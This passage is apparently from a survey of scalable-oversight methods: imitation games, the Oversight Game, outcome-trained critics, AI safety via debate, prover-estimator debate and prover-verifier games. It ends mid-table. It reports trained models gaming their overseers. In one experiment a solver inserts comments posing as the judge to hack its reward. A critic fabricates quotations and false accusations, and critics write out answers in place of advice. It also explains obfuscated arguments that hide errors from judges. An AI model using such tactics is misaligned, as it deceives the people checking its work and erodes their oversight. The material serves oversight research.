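5. The players adjust and repeat until Eva cannot tell the two apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can do no more to resemble the other.

Eva and Arthur are in a zero-sum game. Hugh, the overseer, and Arthur, the model, both want Eva to guess wrong, so they cooperate with each other and compete with her. This cooperation is useful because Hugh must also complete the task. If he only had to fool Eva, he and Arthur could both submit blank pages.

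Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* uses a video game to compare Christiano's scheme with ordinary imitation. Suppose the human sometimes collects a star, and Arthur, the AI system, cannot learn to. Eva may then adopt the rule that any player who collects a star is human. An imitator trained on that rule keeps trying for stars and may score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in some other way. In Christiano's scheme, the human notices the rule and stops collecting stars, so Eva has to find another difference, and so on. She has to train against all of Arthur's past strategies. If she responds only to his latest one, the two can cycle through the same strategies, with Eva losing every time.

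Hugh always succeeds at the task, and Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. So if she can't tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur must be succeeding too.

Arthur can only learn what lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur cannot learn to move. More exactly, training fails if Eva can divide the successful methods into two sets, H and A, such that Hugh cannot learn any method in A and Arthur cannot learn any method in H. In the video game, Hugh can avoid such a division by leaving the stars alone, but the walker and the crawler have no similar option.

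As with ordinary imitation, this limit matters most when the model is stronger than its overseer. Christiano proposes giving Hugh AI assistants, so that the work Arthur has to match improves as the assistants do. He is less sure how often this would work than he is about approval-based training.

The scheme has a safety advantage because it rewards Arthur and Eva only for the guessing game, not for their effects on the world, so training does not favour elaborate plans with harmful results. Arthur also has a reason to avoid catastrophic actions, since Hugh would never take them and they would reveal to Eva that Arthur was acting, provided that Eva can recognise a catastrophe.

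Christiano argues for the proposal but reports no experiments. Its central assumption, that Eva can recognise success, is subject to the informed oversight problem, as in the example of the copied picture. It is also unclear whether Hugh could understand Eva well enough to adapt. Christiano suggests letting him learn by trial and error from detailed feedback, making Eva's model transparent, or training her to explain her guesses. To save labour, Arthur would usually act alone. Occasionally the system would pause before he acted, and Hugh would propose his own action without seeing Arthur's, so that Eva could compare the two.

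### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford University, leaves the model that does the task unchanged and trains a layer around it to decide when the model needs supervision. At each step, the fixed model proposes an action. An AI player then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
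|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can intervene only if the AI asks and the human oversees. The off-switch game is the special case in which there is one decision and the human always oversees.

The theory extends the potential function from a single table to a game with many steps, called a Markov potential game. Let π_AI and π_H be the two players' policies, and let V_AI and V_H be the total reward each can expect from a given state, with later rewards discounted. The game has a potential function Φ if, whenever one player i changes policy from π_i to π_i′ and the other player j does not,

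V_i(π_i′, π_j) − V_i(π_i, π_j) = Φ(π_i′, π_j) − Φ(π_i, π_j).

Overman and Bayati rely on a 2022 result by Leonardos and colleagues: in such a game, players who separately adjust their policies to raise their own reward converge to an equilibrium. Developers can therefore train the two players side by side without a central planner. The identity also lets each value be split into the potential and a term that the player's own policy cannot affect:

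V_AI = Φ + U_AI(π_H) and V_H = Φ + U_H(π_AI).

The first theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in one state. It requires the potential function Φ and an "ask-burden" condition that the switch does not lower U_H. Suppose the switch raises the AI's value by 2. U_AI depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 2. Since U_H has not fallen, the human's value rises by at least 2. Greater autonomy that benefits the AI therefore cannot harm the human. The condition matters because people can gain from being asked. If the questions taught the human something worth 3, the switch would lower U_H by 3 and the human's value would fall by 1.

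The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players identical rewards. But then the theorem is true by definition, since the AI's value and the human's value are the same number. The question becomes whether that number captures what the human cares about. Overman and Bayati propose

R = −λ·[unsafe action] − c_ask·[AI asks] − c_over·[human oversees],

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the penalty λ and the two costs, and specifies which actions are unsafe in each state.

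The second theorem uses this shared reward and assumes that at least one pair of policies is safe, meaning it never leads to an unsafe action. If the players use the safe pair with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, neither can do better by changing its policy alone, provided the pair stays safe. This is because safe pairs never incur the penalty, so their reward is just minus the cost, which is already lowest for this pair.

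The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists among the safe policies, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the next table, the proposed action is unsafe, the human can correct it, and the shared reward has λ = 50 and costs of 0.1 each.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to play and the human to trust. If the human never oversees, asking wastes 0.1 of reward, and if the AI never asks, overseeing wastes the same amount. The convergence result does not rule out the second, bad equilibrium. With these numbers it is easy to escape, because asking gives a higher reward once the human oversees more than one time in 500. Escaping would be harder if supervision reduced the reward more or if the penalty were smaller.

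Overman and Bayati used the same penalty and costs in their first experiment. They trained a program to cross a 10 × 12 grid, then put lava in three places along its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random moves that avoided the lava. Early in training, each player intervened about half the time, and the violation rate was about 15%. The violation rate fell to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and both players ended up intervening at 28.2% of steps. The program still reached its goal. An overseer who was worse at the task could therefore keep the program safe, as long as the overseer knew what was dangerous.

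The players also avoided the lava when only the AI was penalized for asking (0.05) and only the human for overseeing (0.5). The AI asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%. The theory gives little assurance of this result. If the AI gains by switching to playing, the human's discounted return can fall by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the most that the private part of each player's reward can be per step and γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava.

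The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give tonight's party guests access to a smart lock from 8 PM. The request leaves unclear which emails count as invitations and when the access should end. Going ahead without oversight has an 80% chance of a 40-point penalty at the first decision and a 75% chance at the second. Asking and overseeing each carry a 3-point penalty.

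If the assistant never asks, it earns 30 for finishing and loses 62 in expected penalties, for a total of −32. Asking and overseeing at every step yields about −18. Overman and Bayati give about +21 for oversight at only the two risky decisions, but this seems to leave out some deductions. Subtracting them for both players at both decisions, and allowing for the 30% chance that oversight halts the task at the first, gives between +10 and +13. Selective oversight is still clearly the best of the three.

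The two players were copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, each with its own small set of trainable weights. Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30, in ten separate runs.

| | AI asks | Model in the human's role oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky states | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. At risky states, both models chose oversight about 85% of the time before training, probably because they were prompted to do so when a task was risky or ambiguous. Training had a larger effect at safe states, where they had started at 40–50%.

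This is good evidence that two language models can learn to coordinate through a shared reward, but much weaker evidence about human oversight. A language model played the human, and asking and overseeing led to a safe result by design, so the experiment tested when to call for oversight, not whether a person would spot the fault. The description of the state given to the models also included the problem, for example that the user had given no end time, while a stronger model may have information about a danger that no description mentions.

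The guarantees depend on the designer setting rewards that satisfy the conditions. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications to meet, and do not claim that people and AI systems meet them naturally. If the designer of the billing system forgot to class a dropped invoice as unsafe, asking about it would carry a penalty with no benefit. The AI would learn to play rather than ask, and a human who chose to oversee could not stop it.

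Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to model settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the AI's reasons for deferring. They are concerned that humans could lose control by misplacing their trust or having too many decisions to check. They suggest external monitoring for models that deliberately evade oversight, and intend their scheme to complement it.

### Critics paid by the results of their advice

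Developers can train a critic on examples of good criticism, but these are expensive to collect and may require a stronger model to write them. Developers can instead reward the critic only if another model does well when it acts on the criticism.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) call their version of this scheme Caddie. An agent with fixed weights starts a multi-step task. At a randomly chosen step, the critic reads everything so far and writes 16 pieces of advice, each with an analysis and suggestions for what to do next. The agent then continues from that step 16 times, once with each piece of advice. Advice scores 1 if the agent goes on to succeed and 0 if it fails.

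Training then compares the 16 scores. If four of the continuations succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advice behind each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and the advice behind each failure gets about −0.6. The critic becomes more likely to write advice like the advice with positive weights. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the scores are identical, and the program discards the group.

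The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require an agent to combine two to four facts from different passages. The agent and the critic both started as the same model with 4 billion parameters. With 20 passages to search, the agent alone answered 21.56% of questions correctly. An untrained critic raised this to 23.25%, and the trained critic raised it to 46.88%. Kimi K3, a larger model that Polezhaev and colleagues prompted to act as critic, raised it to 29.13%. In a text game about household chores, a critic trained on that game raised the success rate from 23.79% to 49.72%.

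The agent reached 49.69% when trained directly, slightly higher than when it was given a critic. Adding a new critic trained with the improved agent gave the best result, 63.56%.

The small critic also helped a stronger model, Kimi K3, whose score rose from 38.56% to 51.00% with the critic's advice. An untrained critic of the same size lowered the score to 34.44%, so the gain did not come only from having a second model comment. The advice was less useful in other tests. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the critic trained to search Wikipedia raised success from 26.69% to 27.50%, which is within the margin of error. On the web-search benchmark DeepDive, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the same model's success from 48.83% to 44.53%.

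The critic can earn the shared reward by doing the task itself instead of giving good advice. After a few hundred training steps in experiments on step-by-step mathematics, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to follow. If, for example, a hint leads to the right answer 60% of the time and a correct full solution always does, the solution earns more reward. A critic trained this way becomes a second solver, and its ability to help may not carry over to other models or tasks.

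Tasks that require searching make it harder for the critic to give away the answer, because it does not yet have the evidence needed to answer. Polezhaev and colleagues caution that tool use alone does not prevent this. In two of their DeepDive examples, the critic advised the agent to submit a particular paper title, which the agent's own searches had already found. The agent succeeded in both cases, so the advice was useful, but it was closer to giving the answer than to explaining how to find it.

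### Training a critic to judge as well as help

An overseer may want a critic to say whether an answer is right as well as how to improve it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested whether rewarding the results of advice teaches both skills. An "actor" model answered a maths problem, the critic assessed the answer and gave feedback, and the actor revised it. Only the critic learned. The researchers tried three rewards:

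- 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 otherwise;
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

All three rewards failed by making the critic better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers but worse at recognising the other kind. Under the first two, the critic became too cautious and tended to leave answers alone. These two rewards create the same incentive because they differ only by the score of the original answer, which the critic cannot change. Under the third, the critic corrected more errors but did too little to stop the actor from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

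Suppose the critic thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and that advising a change would fix half of wrong answers and spoil half of right ones.

| Critic's advice | Reward for a correct revision | Reward weighted towards corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Change it | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.22 |

The critic's opinion of the answer is the same in both columns, but the better advice differs. Neither reward gives the critic an incentive to state that opinion accurately.

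Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matched the answer key and 0 if not, whatever the actor did next. In the second, it earned 1 if the revised answer was correct, plus a smaller bonus for a correct verdict. Each stage also penalized the critic for drifting too far from the model that stage started with, so the second stage could not easily undo the first.

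The next table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for models with 3 billion parameters. CTRL is an earlier method that trains critics on the results of revision.

| Critic | Actor's final accuracy | Accuracy of the critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Critique-RL with no reward or penalty for verdicts in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% |

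The two-stage method improved the critic's judgement far more than the actor's answers. That judgement may be more valuable to an overseer deciding whether to accept an answer. A critic rewarded only for revisions can lead to almost equally good results from the actor while being much less reliable at judging which answers are right.

The benefit was smaller when the actor was much stronger than the critic. With a 7-billion-parameter critic and a 72-billion-parameter actor, the actor's accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, and the critic's verdicts were right 89.2% of the time. TheoremQA is a harder set of questions from several sciences, which the critic had not trained on. The actor's accuracy there rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, but the critic's verdicts were right only 46.6% of the time. A critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 79% of the time.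 So the critic still gave the actor some useful advice on these questions, but an overseer could not have relied on its verdicts.

### Who measures success

In all four schemes, two players gain from the same success, and something outside the pair decides what counts as success.

| Scheme | Players with a common aim | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting halfway | Human and model, against an evaluator | The evaluator cannot tell their work apart |
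| Oversight Game | Human and AI | No action on a list of unsafe ones, at the lowest cost of supervision |
| Caddie | Critic and agent | The agent completes the task, according to an answer key or the game's rules |
| Critique-RL | Critic and actor | The revised answer and the critic's verdict both agree with an answer key |

The experiments on the last three schemes used tasks where the researchers already had a reliable measure of success. The lava was marked on the map, and the maths problems came with answers. A firm that wants a billing program has no answer key to check it against.

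Xi and colleagues tried one task without an answer key, summarising news articles. A reward model scored the summaries, and the critic was rewarded both for predicting the score and for raising it. The critic's average prediction error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries received higher scores. Because the critic was trained to match the reward model, these results show that it learned to judge summaries only if the reward model's scores are accurate.

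## Competition between equal models before a weaker judge

A firm without an answer key for its billing program has to rely on someone's judgement, and a stronger model may learn to get faulty work past that judge. An overseer who competes directly with such a model should expect to lose. The argument for competition between models is that a second, equally able model can compete in the overseer's place. If it earns reward for exposing faults in the first model's work, the overseer only has to judge the dispute. Any gain in ability that helps one model hide a fault should also help the other find it.

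### Employees smarter than their employer

Christiano imagines an employer who cannot test whether an AI system designed by his much smarter staff would serve him. The employer could pay only for proposals that he understands and finds clearly good, but his staff would then use their ingenuity to convince him. He could also set a standard so strict that only good ideas pass, but applying it might take more work than coming up with the ideas himself. Christiano therefore has team A make proposals and team B criticise them.

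In the version on Arbital, team B, which critiques team A's proposals, would ideally be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to think. How much stronger team B should be depends on how harmful delay is compared with accepting a bad idea. It would also help if team B could observe team A's thinking, and two AI systems might even share the same mental state. This would ease the informed oversight problem, because team B would know what team A knew even though the employer did not.

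A strong critic may be able to find something wrong with any plan. Christiano would let team A answer criticisms or repair its plan over several rounds, and would accept the plan if team B could find no serious fault. If team B claims that the faults are grave but too subtle to explain, or tries to frighten the employer, the employer can declare a tie. He then neither uses the plan nor rewards team B, so team B gains nothing from scare tactics, though he may lose a good plan.

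The teams may also have ulterior motives. Team B might hold back criticism of a plan it wants the employer to adopt, and team A might propose such a plan because it expects this. Christiano proposes making the rewards so large that both teams care much more about winning than about which ideas the employer accepts. He would also hire a new team A after each rejection, so that nobody gains from having a first plan rejected. But the employer cannot directly check whether the rewards are large enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related concern that debaters can be honest and follow the rules while disclosing undesirable information through the transcript.

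The employer also has to decide which of team A's plans to reward. If he pays for plans that sound good before team B has spoken, team A has no reason to fix faults that are hard to spot, and he may have to reject many plans. If he pays only for plans that survive criticism, as in debate, team A has a reason to fix faults in its plans, but also to design plans whose faults team B cannot explain. Christiano prefers the first option, if it works, because team B's failure to find a fault is then more reassuring.

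### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game:

1. Two agents see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and names as winner the agent that gave the most true, useful information.

The debaters can be copies of one model trained by playing against itself, so neither is more capable than the other. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

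"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on vacation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to the choice, so if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska and should lose.

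Irving and colleagues compare this kind of competition to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program has chosen a good move, but can watch two copies of the program finish the game and count the score at the end.

The debate scheme proposed by Irving et al. depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they hope that in every equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope training will be stable near such an equilibrium. Otherwise agents might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent. They say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

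"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it of different answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is a favourable case for debate, because an agent could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them.

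### What a weak judge could decide in theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a more general reason for optimism. We can model the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are solvable in polynomial time. If one agent supplies an argument x, the judge can answer any question in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check quickly.

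A second agent extends this further. Alice now needs an argument x that the judge accepts after every possible reply y from Bob:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

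Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to give a count for each half, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. Her count for the lower half is right, so Bob disputes her count for the upper half, which should be 10. Alice then splits the upper half, and they continue until, after at most seven splits, she has to claim that a single number such as 91 is prime. The judge only has to test that number. For a trillion numbers, 40 splits would be enough.

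The theorem assumes optimal play, which here means Bob always knows which half is wrong. It also replaces the human with a program that never misjudges the final step. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor, but it leaves open whether real debaters could find the winning arguments.

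### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

In another example, Alice falsely claims that a number of several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor, which she can do without knowing where the factor is. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her 100 claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Bob has to guess which interval to dispute, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and his chances get worse each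 time Alice splits the interval again.

Debaters could avoid this by writing out the whole argument in a form that a human can check, as an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, requires. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the version that another AI system can check is short. Splitting an argument and examining one part at a time keeps the debate short but lets Alice hide the error.

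### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, makes a claim. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. After he has given a probability for the claim, each round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
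2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. A program works out what these imply for the current claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

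If Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 but his probabilities for its parts imply 0.6, Alice gains in proportion to the difference of 0.3 for saying that 0.9 was too high. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each has a 1% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know which one does, so she can expect Bob's probability for any interval she picks to be wrong by only about 0.01. After another split, it is wrong by about 0.0001, so she gets almost no reward from an error that neither of them can find.

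Bob could use the same strategy against an honest argument. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof with 100 necessary steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1% chance for each. His probabilities imply that the conclusion is false, yet his probability for each step is only 0.01 from the truth, so Alice again has little to gain by picking one. The protocol cannot distinguish this correct proof from the obfuscated one.

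Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In the 100-step proof, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to change, so ρ is 100.

An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence is more stable. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. For the majority to disappear, 2 of the 8 would have to be wrong. If those 2 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority disappears with certainty, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust arguments that depend delicately on many imprecise judgements anyway. This seems reasonable for evidence about a drug but less so for a long mathematical proof or a computer program,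 where one wrong step can matter.

Their theorem gives two guarantees. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to divide the problem, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d sets the number of rounds. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

P(prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

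where η is a margin of error. This limit doesn't require stability. Unstable arguments therefore make the scheme less useful, since it rejects some true claims, but dishonest provers still cannot win with them on average. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability, which had made the main theorem wrong.

The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the difference can be large, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two as comparable. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096. The margin η has to be smaller than this to separate honest provers from dishonest ones, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows as 1/η². If η is a tenth of the payoff, 1/η² is about 1.7 billion. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can divide an argument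 into only a few parts.

Stability here is a property of arguments, and even if every argument in a game is stable, the players may never learn to play it well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover answers correctly with high probability at any approximate equilibrium in which it commits to a strategy and the estimator responds, but they do not show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

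Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such players. Both started as copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters and debated questions about long passages of text. The players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled on strategies that conveyed no information, and they did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small scale is not the only cause. But they trained for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or at most 20 times, so the models may have been too weak or had too little training.

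### Experiments with prompted debaters

Most experiments on debate have used prompted models that were not trained to win. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words but the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations from the story. In the consultancy version, the model argues for the wrong answer half the time.

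Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this design and found a large benefit. Model judges answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the story or a debate. The researchers had the debaters generate several arguments and kept the most persuasive, without training the debaters. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

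*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything but was less able than the models it judged. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, so part of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters showing the judge text it had not read. That is useful, but easier than helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

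Human judges may also have opinions about the model before they hear any arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The chatbot people consulted was right on three of every four questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers.

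| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 75% |
| People who read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| People who did not | 69% |

The arguments gave no significant overall benefit, and neither group beat accepting the chatbot's answer. The arguments did make people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. The study tested a weak form of debate, with no rebuttals and no training to win. In a second study, people became more confident in a chatbot's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

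Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree, this was closer to a second opinion than to a zero-sum contest. The table shows how much the judge improved over consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

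| Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 |

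The last two changes were not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This would be valuable in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

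This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a revised account, in which debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training without changing the models' weights by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no significant difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the selection may have been too mild for the proposer to learn how to get past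 a fixed critic.

### Training the debaters

Experiments with prompted models cannot show what happens once debaters learn which arguments work on the judge. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, on questions about stories that the judge could not read. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment tested how well they argued, not whether they would learn to give better answers.

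*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the answers themselves. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the experiment's mathematics problems. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

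The same model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The payoffs always added to 1, so the incentives were the same as in a zero-sum game. Except in one comparison run, the judge alone determined the reward, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

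| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues caution that their statistics make it look more certain than it is. They consider it more important that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when she trained with Bob, whereas with the judge alone it fell after peaking while her reward kept rising. Developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training, so this stability is a considerable practical advantage.

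Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts in her reasoning.

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This is evidence against relying on the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, since the critic kept winning against correct solutions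 until his critiques were limited in length.

Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when his prompt told him to confirm them, because he earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. In a separate experiment, Bob earned reward for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not it favoured Alice. He improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The reason may be that the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely.

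The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy recovered almost to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference, which matches the result from prompted models.

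The evidence on training the critic is less consistent. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was enough, while in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic. Allowing draws, which are much like Christiano's ties, did not help either. The results may differ because full training gives Alice many more chances to discover what a fixed critic misses.

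Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Alice and Bob kept undoing each other's progress by pairing versions from nearby points in training. Both improved at first, then seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging for a contest between equals, but the two players shared weights, and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training steady.

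Debate may also look more effective in mathematics than it would in other subjects, because a judge can often check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones on questions that have no objective answer. But their task was harder than necessary in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in Alice's reasoning did not establish that, so Bob and the judge might still have to solve the problem themselves.

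## Rewards that mix cooperation and competition

Purely opposed rewards can lead a critic to attack correct solutions, as in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues. With a shared reward, the checker may never learn to check if the model never gains by misleading it. A designer can avoid choosing between these problems by setting each player's payoff separately. Two players can then cooperate on some questions and compete on others, or a model can help the overseer in one role and try to fool it in another. Mixed rewards can still lead to a bad result for both players, as in the earlier game of inspection and disclosure.

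### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game for yes-or-no questions. The prover, a powerful but untrusted network, sends a message to the verifier, a weaker network that people trust. The verifier then answers the question and earns reward if it is right. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes.

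| Right answer | Verifier gains from | Prover gains from | Their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
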